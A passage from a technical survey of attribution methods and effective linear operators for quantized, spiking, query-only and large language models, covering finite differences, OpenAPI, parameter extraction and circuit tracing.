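**A bias for the rounding error.** One can instead write $Q(x) = x + e(x)$ and hold the rounding error $e(x)$ fixed. For $x = 0.8$, which rounds to 1, the error is 0.2, so the quantizer has a gain of 1 and a constant of 0.2. This also reproduces the output exactly, and it works for inputs that round to zero. However, the constants are not attributed to any particular input. They are small when the quantization steps are fine, but a binary unit with an input of 0.01 has a constant of 0.99, so the bias terms can contain most of a binary network's output.

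**Differences over a full step.** A central difference takes the outputs at equal distances above and below the input and divides their difference by the distance between the two points. The result depends heavily on this distance.

| Distance to each side of 0.8 | Outputs below and above | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.0 |

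The smallest distance doesn't reach a jump, so it gives a slope of zero. The middle distance crosses the jump at 0.75, and dividing the jump's full height by this short distance gives a slope above 1.0. At an input of 1.0, the same distance would give zero. The largest distance gives 1.0 at every input, because raising the input by one step of 0.5 always raises the output by 0.5. A distance of 0.25 to each side also gives 1.0, because the two points are then one step apart.

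Taking a difference over a full quantization step stops working when the input exceeds the quantizer's largest level. If the quantizer never returns more than 1.5, an input of 4 gives a difference of zero. A full step at the network's input also may not produce a full step at the quantizers inside it, which is a problem when one can only compute differences on the whole model.

**Averaging over noise.** Adding random noise before the quantizer and averaging the outputs smooths out the steps. If the noise is uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, an input of 0.8 returns 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1.0 in the other 60%, for an average of 0.8. An input of 0.85 returns 0.85 on average, so the averaged quantizer has a slope of 1.

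One has to average the outputs before taking the slope, because with a noise term $u$,

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x+u)\big] = 1, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[Q'(x+u)\big] = 0.$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy runs, so it still gives zero for a quantized network unless those gradients are computed with a substitute slope. Yin and colleagues make the same distinction for training, where the gradient for each example is zero but the gradient of the average loss over random data is useful.

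The slope also depends on the amount of noise. With Gaussian noise, the slope at 0.8 is practically zero for a standard deviation of 0.01, 2.42 for 0.05 and 1.01 for 0.25. Even with enough noise, averaging takes many runs. The average of 100 runs typically has an error of about 0.024, which is about half the change we want to detect when the input moves by 0.05. Using the same random numbers for both inputs reduces the error in the measured change.

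For evenly spaced levels, the last three remedies all give a slope of 1, the same as the identity version of the straight-through estimator. They effectively remove the quantizer, and only the version with a bias term adds back the quantizer's effect.

### Comparing their predictions

The table applies each description of the quantizer, computed at 0.8, to other inputs.

| Description | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
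|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quantizer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Derivative of zero, with a constant of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Secant gain | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gain of 1, with the rounding error as a bias | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Average over one step of noise | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The derivative works best for tiny changes and worst for large ones. Treating the rounding error as a bias keeps the prediction within one step of the correct value, because each rounding error is at most half a step. The error of the secant gain has no such limit and grows with the input.

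The treatment of small inputs matters more when several units work together. Consider a network with two inputs and two quantizers,

$$y = Q(x_1) + 2\,Q(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x = (0.8,\ 0.6).$$

The quantizers receive 0.8 and 0.2 and return 1.0 and 0, so the output is 1.0. The secant gains are 1.25 and 0, so the operator is (1.25, 0), which attributes the whole output to $x_1$. With gains of 1, the operator is (3, −2) and the bias is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the output is again 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0.

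When $x_2$ is set to zero, both quantizers return 1.0 and the output rises to 3.0. The secant operator predicts no change. The version with a bias predicts 2.2, which is too low but correctly shows that $x_2$ matters. In the original run, $x_2$ suppressed a signal, and a gain can be zero either because a signal was suppressed or because there was never one. For a quantized network, I would therefore choose the operator with a bias, even though the secant gains look tidier. The exception is a change too small to cross any threshold. When $x_2$ goes from 0.6 to 0.59, the output stays at 1.0, but the version with a bias predicts 1.02.

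### Spiking networks

Spiking networks, which imitate biological neurons, have the same problem, but each neuron's output has only two levels. The neuron adds its inputs to an internal potential, which leaks away over time. It sends a spike when the potential crosses a threshold and otherwise sends nothing, so the derivative of its output with respect to the potential is zero except at the threshold.

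An early way of explaining these networks without gradients is the Spike Activation Map (SAM) of Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*. It highlights neurons that fire in quick succession. Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, added the network's weights in a method called Temporal Spike Attribution. Each neuron gets a score from its past spikes,

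$$N_i(t) = \sum_{t' \le t} w_{t'}\, e^{-\gamma (t - t')},$$

where $w_{t'}$ is 1 if the neuron fired at time $t'$, and $\gamma$ sets how fast old spikes lose influence. In one version, $w_{t'}$ is 0 when the neuron was silent. In the other it is $-1/B$, where $B$ is the number of neurons in the layer. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and ten neurons, a neuron that fired now and two steps ago has a score of 1.37 if silence counts for nothing and 1.31 if it counts slightly against the neuron.

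The method puts these scores in a diagonal matrix for each layer, multiplies the diagonal matrices with the weight matrices, and scales the result by the predicted class probabilities. The product has the same form as a ReLU network's operator, with spike scores in place of the mask. But the scores are not the neurons' gains, so the product doesn't reproduce the output and isn't an effective operator.

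Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognize household activities from sensor data. They changed the most important parts of the input first and measured how well the networks maintained their predictions. Lower scores indicate a better explanation.

| Hidden and output layers | Silence counted | Spikes only | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.633 | 0.655 |
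| 3 | 0.154 | 0.505 | 0.377 |

Counting the absence of spikes improved the explanations at every depth, so this absence influenced the predictions. A silent neuron has an output of zero and therefore a secant gain of zero, so an operator built from secant gains would omit this information.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that their maps change little when the input changes slightly, especially in deeper networks. However, the two-layer network's maps are hundreds of times smaller than the one-layer network's, because the method repeatedly multiplies by weights below 1. A small absolute change therefore doesn't mean that a map is stable. They also observed that attributions in deep networks tended to alternate between positive and negative, possibly because of the same repeated multiplication.

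In *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023) used the substitute slopes from training instead. They adapted plain gradients and integrated gradients to spikes, and tested the resulting attribution maps by deleting and inserting pixels or single spikes. The maps identified influential inputs and took far less computation than methods that treat the network as a black box. Like other deletion tests, these check only how the inputs are ranked, so the attributions could still add up to the wrong total.

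### Removing noise one patch at a time

*Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) reports wrong totals for small trained image transformers in which each attention weight is either 0 or 1. With substitute slopes, the sum of the pixels' integrated gradients differed from the actual change in the output by a median of 24% in the spiking version and 27% in a version whose only binary units were the attention weights. The simple quantizer has a similar shortfall, since a substitute slope of 1 attributes 0.8 to an input that raised the output by 1.0.

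Sotero and colleagues also interpret the substitute slope in terms of noise. Suppose a binary unit fires when its input $h$ plus random noise exceeds zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution of scale $1/\beta$, the unit fires with probability $\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The slope of this probability with respect to $h$ is exactly the logistic substitute often used in training. A substitute slope therefore describes a noisy version of the unit, and a steeper one corresponds to less noise.

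Choosing one amount of noise is difficult, though. As the noise in a trained spiking network decreased, the network's output changed gradually over a wide range of noise scales. Half of the total change had occurred by the time the noise scale fell to 0.18, and 90% by 0.027. The training slopes correspond to scales of 0.10 and 0.14, so they describe the network partway through this transition.

Their own attribution method covers the whole range and uses no gradients.

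1. Add so much noise to every binary unit that it fires at random, but at the same average rate as in the original run on that image.
2. Reduce the noise in stages. Within each stage, reduce it for one image patch at a time, in random order.
3. After each reduction, credit the change in the output to the patch whose units just became less noisy.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and average the credits.

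If the output is 2 with full noise, 5 after removing the noise from one patch, and then 4 after also removing it from a second, the patches receive credits of 3 and −1. The credits always add up to the total change, here 2, because each is the difference between successive outputs. So, as with reconstruction, the exact sum is not evidence that the credits are right.

The better evidence comes from six tests that delete or insert patches, using black, blurred or grey filling. The new noise method had an average rank of 3.33 among ten methods. Shapley sampling, which removes patches in many random orders, did slightly better, at 3.28, with blurred filling. But each version of Shapley sampling did best on the tests that used its own filling and fell as low as sixth or seventh on others, while the noise method never ranked below fourth. Sotero and colleagues rightly conclude that such tests favour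 methods that remove patches in the same way as the test.

The method takes a lot of compute, with 13,328 forward passes for an image of 64 patches. It is also somewhat unstable, as maps from two halves of the random samples correlate at only 0.63. The results depend on the initial noise too. In a variant that heated only the attention links, replacing their original firing rates with an even chance made the maps no better than random scores. In the network with binary attention but ordinary MLPs, the method ranked only eighth overall, because information could reach the output without passing through a noisy unit. All the networks were small, and the best reached 64.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. The method also produces only one score per patch, so it doesn't provide a matrix that one could apply to another input.

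### Binary and integer-only networks

*Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (Widdicombe and Julier, 2021) is the most direct test of attribution for binary image networks. They compared five ordinary networks with five whose weights and activations are mostly 1 or −1, all trained on ImageNet. They used straight-through slopes to compute the binary networks' gradients.

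Plain gradient maps looked much the same for both kinds of network. SmoothGrad usually works best with 10% to 20% noise, but it made some binary networks' maps noisier. Binary networks needed only about 2% to 6% noise, and at 50% their maps were almost random. Widdicombe and Julier suggest that binary networks amplify small disturbances. This is plausible because even slight noise can flip a unit whose input is close to zero, and every flip changes the unit's output by 2.

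GradCAM often highlighted the background, and in one case returned a blank map. Only one of the five binary networks consistently gave sensible results. Widdicombe and Julier could not isolate the cause. They judged all these maps by eye, on a few pictures. A normal-looking map is weak evidence here, because the substitute gradients come from a smoother function than the one the network computes. They also didn't test whether the maps predict how the network responds when the picture changes.

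There appears to be no published test of an effective operator on a binary network or an integer-only network (one that runs entirely in integer arithmetic), or of attribution maps on an integer-only network. Testing effective operators would be straightforward on a small image classifier. One could record the input and output of every quantizer, build one operator from secant gains and another from gains of 1 with the rounding errors as biases, and replay both in ordinary arithmetic. Swapping in patches from similar photographs, as with vision transformers, would show which operator better describes the network and how quickly that operator's errors grow as the quantization steps get coarser.

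## Models open only to forward passes or queries

The methods described so far record a network's gates, gains or rounding errors while it runs. Companies that sell access to a model usually let customers only query it. Some researchers have the whole model but can only run it forward, for example because gradients need too much memory. In both cases, one can change the input slightly and compare the outputs, which gives the Jacobian, but one can learn much less about the frozen operator from the outputs alone.

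### One difference per input number

One can estimate column $j$ of the Jacobian by raising input coordinate $j$ by a small step $h$, subtracting the original output from the new one, and dividing by $h$. The ReLU network with biases from the first section returns (1, 11) at (2, 1). It returns (0.9, 11.3) at (2.1, 1) and (1.4, 11.3) at (2, 1.1), so with $h = 0.1$ the columns are (−1, 3) and (4, 3). These columns form the same matrix that replay needed the mask to compute.

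This forward difference takes $n+1$ queries for $n$ input numbers. Central differences take $2n$ and are usually more accurate. The number of outputs doesn't change these counts if each query returns all of them.

| Input | Numbers | Forward differences | Central differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image, 28 by 28 | 784 | 785 | 1,568 |
| Ten token embeddings in Llama 3.2 3B | 30,720 | 30,721 | 61,440 |
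| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 150,529 | 301,056 |

At 100 queries per second, forward differences on the colour image take about 25 minutes.

### Step size and numerical noise

A large step gives the wrong slope because the function curves, and a small step gives the wrong slope because rounding errors in the two outputs are large compared with their difference. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the error in the gradient of one output. If each output is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the bounds are

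$$\text{forward: } \sqrt{n}\left(\frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2\epsilon}{h}\right), \qquad \text{central: } \sqrt{n}\left(\frac{Mh^2}{6} + \frac{\epsilon}{h}\right),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $M$ limits how fast the second derivatives change. The best step balances curvature against noise. The table gives the step that makes the two parts equal when $L = M = 1$, followed by the resulting bound for a single input number.

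| Error in each output | Forward: step, bound | Central: step, bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 (typical of 32-bit arithmetic) | 0.0006, 0.0006 | 0.008, 0.00002 |
| 0.00005 (output rounded to four decimals) | 0.014, 0.014 | 0.067, 0.0015 |
| 0.001 (typical of 16-bit arithmetic) | 0.063, 0.063 | 0.18, 0.011 |

An outside user doesn't know $L$ or $M$, but in practice can try several step sizes and look for a range in which the estimate stays the same. In a network with rounded activations, this search can produce an estimate of zero.

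### When a few directions are enough

Querying the model at two points, a small step forward and a small step back from $x$ along any direction $v$, gives the product $J(x)\,v$. A question that can be answered with a few such products therefore takes only a few queries, however large the input is.

*JaRS* uses this to find regions that an image generator has memorized from its training data. In ordinary regions, each pixel that the generator's denoiser produces is roughly an average of nearby noisy pixels, so the entries in its row of the Jacobian add up to about 1. In a memorized region, the output depends little on the noisy input, so the sum falls toward zero. Individual entries can't separate the two cases, because an average over many pixels also gives each one a tiny weight.

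Adding the same small amount to every number in one input channel changes each output by approximately that amount times the sum of the output's Jacobian row over that channel. Stable Diffusion's latent image has four channels, so computing these sums with central differences takes eight forward passes, while the whole Jacobian would take 32,768. A backward pass would give a different result because it sums columns instead of rows, and a trained denoiser's Jacobian generally isn't symmetric.

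The researchers also computed the full Jacobian for 37 pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The median row sum was 0.88 in ordinary pictures and 0.41 inside copied regions. On pictures with a copied part, the maps' overlap with the true region scored 0.969 out of 1, against 0.913 for the best earlier method. On a mixture that also included ordinary pictures and complete copies, an earlier method scored slightly higher, 0.945 against 0.931. The researchers also altered the prompt to prevent copying. The copied part survived in 20.5% of cases when they regenerated the whole picture, but in only 9.0% when they regenerated just the region marked by the map. This is good evidence that the row sums reflect something real in the model's behaviour.

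With a step of 0.003, 32-bit arithmetic matched automatic differentiation to within 0.01%, but reduced precision gave errors of about 20%. If the true slope is near 1, output noise of only about 0.0006 is enough to cause a 20% error, and the rounding error of 16-bit numbers is close to that size.

The method needs access to the denoiser at an intermediate stage of generation, which a public image service doesn't normally offer. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses random finite differences to encourage a sparse Jacobian during training without computing it.

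### Random directions and regression

The steps can follow any $n$ independent directions, not only the input axes, because each difference gives one linear equation for the unknown weights. In the ReLU example, the first output changes at a rate of −1 along (1, 0) and 3 along (1, 1). The equations $a_1 = -1$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 3$ give the correct row, (−1, 4).

A common shortcut multiplies each direction by the rate along it and averages the results. Here it gives half the sum of (−1, 0) and (3, 3), or (1, 1.5), which has the wrong sign for the first input. With Gaussian random directions, the average converges to the gradient, but slowly. For a linear function with $n$ inputs, the typical error after $N$ directions is $\sqrt{(n+1)/N}$ times the gradient's length. With 784 inputs, the error is about as large as the gradient after 784 directions, and reducing it to 10% takes 78,500, whereas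 solving the equations gives the exact gradient from 784.

In *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019), Berahas and colleagues reach the same conclusion for smooth functions with noise. They find that the averaging methods need at least on the order of $n$ directions for an accurate gradient, with larger constants than finite differences, and see no advantage in them for standard optimization. But solving equations magnifies the noise when the directions are nearly parallel.

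With more queries than unknowns, one can fit the weights by least squares, which averages out random noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses this kind of regression alongside SmoothGrad. If the perturbations are Gaussian, the fit includes a constant term and there are enough samples, the fitted slope equals the gradient averaged over the same perturbations. It therefore estimates the Jacobian only if the perturbations are small. For a ReLU with an input of 0.5, the true slope is 1, but regression with noise of standard deviation 1 gives 0.69, because the noise switches the unit off 31% of the time.

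### Exact recovery in one linear region

Inside a linear region there is no curvature, so a few queries can recover the local map exactly. The difficulty is knowing whether all the queries fell in the same region. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, solve this problem with one extra equation. Their method, OpenAPI, works on classifiers that return a probability for each label. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two labels' scores, which is affine within a region:

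$$\ln\frac{p_c(x)}{p_{c'}(x)} = D^\top x + B.$$

The vector $D$ has $n$ entries and $B$ is a single number, so $n+1$ queries are enough to solve for them. But $n+1$ equations nearly always have a solution, even if the points lie in different regions and the solution is meaningless. Cong and colleagues therefore use $n+2$ points: the original input and $n+1$ random ones. If all the equations have a common solution, the points share one local map with probability 1. Otherwise, the method halves the box from which it draws the points and tries again.

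Suppose the two outputs of the ReLU example are scores for two labels. The score difference, the second output minus the first, is 10 at (2, 1), 14 at (3, 1) and 7.5 at (2, 2.5). Solving these three equations gives $D = (4, -1.67)$ and $B = 3.67$, which predicts 12.33 at (3, 2). The network gives 13 there, so the check fails. This happens because the blocked hidden unit becomes active at (2, 2.5). With the points (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1), the solution is $D = (4, -1)$ and $B = 3$, which correctly predicts 10.3 at (2.1, 1.1).

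Even with a perfect solution, OpenAPI can recover only the differences between the operator's rows, because adding the same row to every label's weights changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

#### Results on small images

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on two kinds of model, a ReLU network with three hidden layers and a decision tree with a linear classifier in each leaf, using 28 by 28 pictures of digits and clothing. They compared the recovered weights with the true weights, computed from the models' parameters. OpenAPI was the most accurate of the query-based methods on all four combinations of model and dataset, and all its accepted points lay in the correct region.

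Methods with a fixed step were less reliable. Central differences with a step of 0.0001 crossed into another region for 0.5% of the clothing pictures and 1% of the digits on the ReLU network, but never on the tree. Much smaller steps avoided this but increased numerical error, especially when the classifier gave one class a probability close to 1. Ridge regression did badly because its penalty on large weights tended to push it toward a constant function when the perturbations were small.

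OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 rounds for the clothing network and 10.8 for the digit network. With 785 new points per round, that is roughly 8,100 to 8,500 queries per picture. By the last round, the box had typically shrunk to between one and two thousandths of its starting size, which is narrower than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. An interface that accepts only such files would reject the queries the method needs. The exact map also may not predict the effect of blanking out a pixel, because that usually moves the input much further than the width of the box.

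In a test that altered up to 200 pixels in order of importance, OpenAPI's weights usually did better than gradient methods that had full access to the model. The advantage probably comes from explaining the contrast between labels instead of one label's probability. Cong and colleagues credit the exactness of OpenAPI's weights, but full access would give the same weights exactly, as the gradient of the log ratio of two labels' probabilities.

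### Why smooth transformers have no linear regions

Smooth language models have no input regions where a single matrix stays valid. Using ReLUs in the MLPs doesn't change this, because softmax attention and normalization are not piecewise linear.

A smooth activation such as Swish can appear to pass the consistency check if the steps are small enough. A line through Swish's values at 1 and 1.1 misses its value at 0.9 by 0.0030. Halving the distances reduces the miss to about a quarter, 0.00076, but further halving never brings it to zero. After ten halvings the miss is about 0.000000003, which is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit number, so any real implementation has to tolerate it. The measured slope is then the Jacobian, not the frozen gain. For a transformer, passing the check therefore means only that the steps were small compared with the curvature and the rounding.

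### Three networks that compute the same product

The first section gave two frozen operators for the product $x_1 x_2$ at (3, 2). The operator is (2, 0) if $x_2$ is the gate and (0, 3) if $x_1$ is. A network that gates $x_1$ by $x_2$ and a network that does the reverse therefore have different frozen operators, but they return the same output for every query. A procedure that uses only outputs must return the same operator for both networks, so it is wrong for at least one of them, however many queries it makes and however precise its arithmetic is.

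One might object that multiplication is symmetric, so that calling one factor the gate is just a label. If so, the frozen operators of these two networks differ only because of the label, which is hardly a point in their favour. But the argument doesn't depend on labels. A third network can compute the same product with two squaring units:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2.$$

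At (3, 2) the units receive 5 and 1. The secant gain of a squaring unit equals its input, so the frozen operator is $\tfrac14\big[5\,(1, 1) - (1, -1)\big] = (1, 1.5)$, and applying it to (3, 2) again gives 6. No query can detect that this network has different internal parts. All three networks have the Jacobian (2, 3) at this input.

Queries can still determine some effective operators. The rank-one matrix built from the input and the output needs only one query, and is worthless. A more informative choice averages the Jacobian along the straight line from zero to the input:

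$$f(x) - f(0) = \left(\int_0^1 J(tx)\,dt\right) x.$$

This is the matrix form of integrated gradients. For the product at (3, 2) it gives (1, 1.5), the same as the frozen operator of the squaring network. They match because, in a network with one hidden layer, no biases, and units that return zero for zero, the average slope of each unit along this line equals its secant gain. Queries can therefore recover the frozen operator of a network known to have this form. In deeper networks the hidden values don't generally move along straight lines, so the two operators can differ. Computing the average for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about six million queries, using 20 points on the line and central differences at each.

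#### Should an explanation depend on the implementation?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires implementation invariance, which means that two networks that agree on every input must receive the same attributions. Gradients satisfy this requirement because of the chain rule. Layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLIFT, break it because they multiply ratios of finite differences, which don't obey the chain rule. Frozen operators break it too, because secant gains are also ratios of finite differences. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy the requirement, and warns that other attributions may carry information about the architecture.

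Someone who wants to know how a network computes its output needs exactly that information. An attribution that satisfies the requirement cannot distinguish the three product networks, and queries cannot produce one that does.

The requirement still guards against a real problem, because some methods give different results when the network is changed in ways that don't affect its outputs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives the image classifier VGG-19 extra neurons whose effects cancel, so its outputs stay the same. A version of relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions then assigns almost all the credit to parts of the image that cannot affect the score. The frozen operator of a ReLU network avoids this failure because it keeps the negative contributions, so the added terms cancel.

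Attention without a softmax gives the same output whether one multiplies queries by keys first or keys by values first. You et al. trained small networks with such attention on handwritten digits and confirmed that the half-and-half relevance rule is also sensitive to the order here. Freezing the queries and keys would give the same operator either way, since both orders apply the same linear map to the values. So the factors the analyst freezes can determine which rearrangements change a frozen operator.

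### What a known architecture adds

Recovering the frozen operator requires knowing how the network is built, unless the operator equals the Jacobian, as it does in ReLU networks. Research on recovering parameters from queries shows how much this knowledge can add. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered the weights of small ReLU networks and called piecewise linearity their only fundamental assumption. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) extended recovery to single transformer blocks with about a million parameters, including blocks with smooth SwiGLU units.

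Zheng and colleagues show that queries determine two matrices for each attention head, up to the order of the heads. One is the product of the query and key matrices, which produces the attention scores. The other is the product of the value and output matrices, which the head applies to the attended tokens. Queries cannot determine the four matrices separately, because different sets have the same products. This ambiguity doesn't affect the frozen operator of attention, which depends only on the attention weights and the product of the value and output matrices.

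In a gated MLP, queries can show which signal passes through Swish, because Swish$(a)\,b$ and $a\,$Swish$(b)$ are different functions. The analyst chooses which branch to freeze, even when all the weights are public, so queries can't determine it.

### Text interfaces

Zheng and colleagues also assume that one can send the block any list of numbers. A commercial language model accepts only text, which changes by whole tokens, so one can't take the small steps that a finite difference needs. One could replace a token with thousands of others and fit a linear map to the results, but these changes are so large that the map would not be the Jacobian.

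Interfaces that return only text require more queries, because the user has to estimate probabilities by repeated sampling. Measuring a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 samples.

A text interface does allow the user to leave out one token at a time. If the interface returns the probability of a given response, this takes $n$ calls for a prompt of $n$ tokens, plus one for the full prompt. The results measure the actual effects of removing each token, but they don't form an effective operator because, as with gated units, they need not add up to the output.

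#### Estimating many deletions at once

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all these deletion effects with fewer runs of the model. The method gives each token a continuous weight in the attention layers, from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), and approximates the response's log-probability by a Taylor series around the full prompt. The first-order terms are slopes, like the entries of a Jacobian, and the higher-order terms correct for deletion being a large change.

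A forward-only version measures the series along random directions and combines the results into an estimate for each token. At first order, this is the averaging shortcut described above, and it also converges slowly. The main method also uses backpropagation, which gives the first-order terms exactly and reduces the noise in the others.

Both versions assume that the terms of the series shrink quickly. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, forward-only sketching then needs on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations. The main method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of prompt length. For a prompt of $n = 10{,}000$ tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, forward-only sketching would need about 92,000 evaluations and the main method about 215. Deleting every token directly would take 10,000 calls, far fewer than forward-only sketching.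 At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, forward-only sketching would need only about 920 evaluations, fewer than direct deletion.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the main method's rate by more than a constant factor. Their proof covers methods with access to gradients, so the limit also applies to forward-only methods.

In the experiment, Llama 3.2 1B answered one question from 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers computed the effect of that passage directly and used sketches for the other 11. With the same number of sketches, the estimates varied less with backpropagation than with forward passes alone. The estimated sizes of the Taylor terms fell over the first four orders, as the theory assumes. The researchers call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that direct deletion may be faster with so few passages.

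Neither version works through a text interface, because both need continuous weights inside the attention layers. A user who can only send text still needs one call per deleted token or passage.

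## Large language models and long inputs

Having a model's weights removes the limits of query access, but computing a frozen operator for a large language model still takes a lot of computing resources. How much depends on whether one wants to study a larger model, a longer prompt or more prompts. The detached Jacobian, the frozen operator computed by automatic differentiation, reproduces a model's output apart from rounding, whatever the size of the model or the length of the prompt. But it takes a lot of storage, and each result covers only one prompt. Two methods from the AI company Anthropic, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens, give up some of that exactness, which has made it possible to use them on production models.

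### The cost of the full matrices

Qwen 3 14B represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, so each token's matrix has about 26 million entries. Storing that matrix in double precision, which uses 8 bytes per number, takes 0.21 GB. One matrix per token explains only the prediction that follows the last token. Explaining the prediction at every position takes one matrix for the first position, two for the second, and so on.

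| Tokens in the prompt | Storage for one prediction | Storage for every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 400 | 84 GB | 17 TB |
| 10,000 | 2.1 TB | 10,500 TB |
| 100,000 | 21 TB | 1,050,000 TB |

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reports that recovering the linear operator for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds in Llama 3.2 3B, using 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The same prompt took 20 seconds in Qwen 3 14B, using 64-bit arithmetic on a GPU with 40 GB. Qwen's 14 billion weights take up about 112 GB at 64-bit precision, so Golden must have kept part of the model off the GPU or stored the weights at a lower precision.

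For a model of this width, automatic differentiation needs 5,120 backward passes, one for each output number, and each pass computes one row of every token's matrix. Replay, which uses no gradients, needs 5,120 runs for each token, or about 41,000 for eight tokens, so its disadvantage grows with the length of the prompt.

Many questions can be answered without the full matrices. For example, a single backward pass through the frozen network is enough to find how much each token contributed to the score of one predicted word. The pass returns 5,120 numbers per token, or 4.1 GB for 100,000 tokens, and their dot product with the token's embedding gives that token's contribution. The patching experiments on frozen transformers required only products of this kind. Storage is mainly a problem when computing the singular vectors.

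### Finding only the strongest patterns

One can find the strongest singular vectors without storing the matrix, as LinearScope did for images, by multiplying a vector alternately by the matrix and its transpose. This turns almost any starting vector toward the strongest input pattern. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 1, each round multiplies them by 9 and 1, so (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1).

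Lanczos iteration speeds this up by keeping the vectors from earlier rounds and looking for their best combination. In the example, subtracting (1, 1) from (9, 1) gives (8, 0), which already points exactly along the strongest pattern. At a width of 5,120, sixteen pairs of input and output patterns take 1.3 MB per token instead of 210 MB.

Golden implemented the method for Gemma 3 4B and computed the top 16 singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens. The longest prompt tested on a GPU with 80 GB of memory had over 400 tokens, and for that prompt Golden computed only the top singular vector for each token. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

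The method loses exact reconstruction, which matters most for the longest prompts. The uninformative matrix built from only the input and the output also has one pattern per token, so computing a single singular vector per token isn't enough to tell whether the operator contains anything more. Sixteen per token could be enough, but one would have to check how much of the output they reproduce together.

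### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model. Like Golden, they froze the attention weights and the normalization denominators. But they did not have to choose which branch of a gated MLP to freeze, because they replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs.

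The transcoder consists of features, learned units that are each active on few tokens and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the best transcoder replaced the small model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore record the difference between every MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a fixed error term. The corrected network then matches all the original activations and outputs on that prompt.

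As with effective operators, this match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder that always returned zero would also produce a match, because the error terms would supply the MLPs' entire output. The useful measurement is how much of the model's output depends on the error terms.

Because everything between the features is linear, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions:

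$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its weight on feature $t$ through the frozen network. Token embeddings and error terms contribute to the sum in the same way. Suppose two earlier features have activations of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and an error term adds 0.4. The later feature receives 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. The two features explain half of this, and the other half has no explanation.

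An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error terms. With ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, 37% traced back to the tokens. Error terms can have a much larger share when the prompt is unusual. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

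Longer prompts also make the graphs harder to read. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers prune the graphs, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

#### Do the graphs predict interventions?

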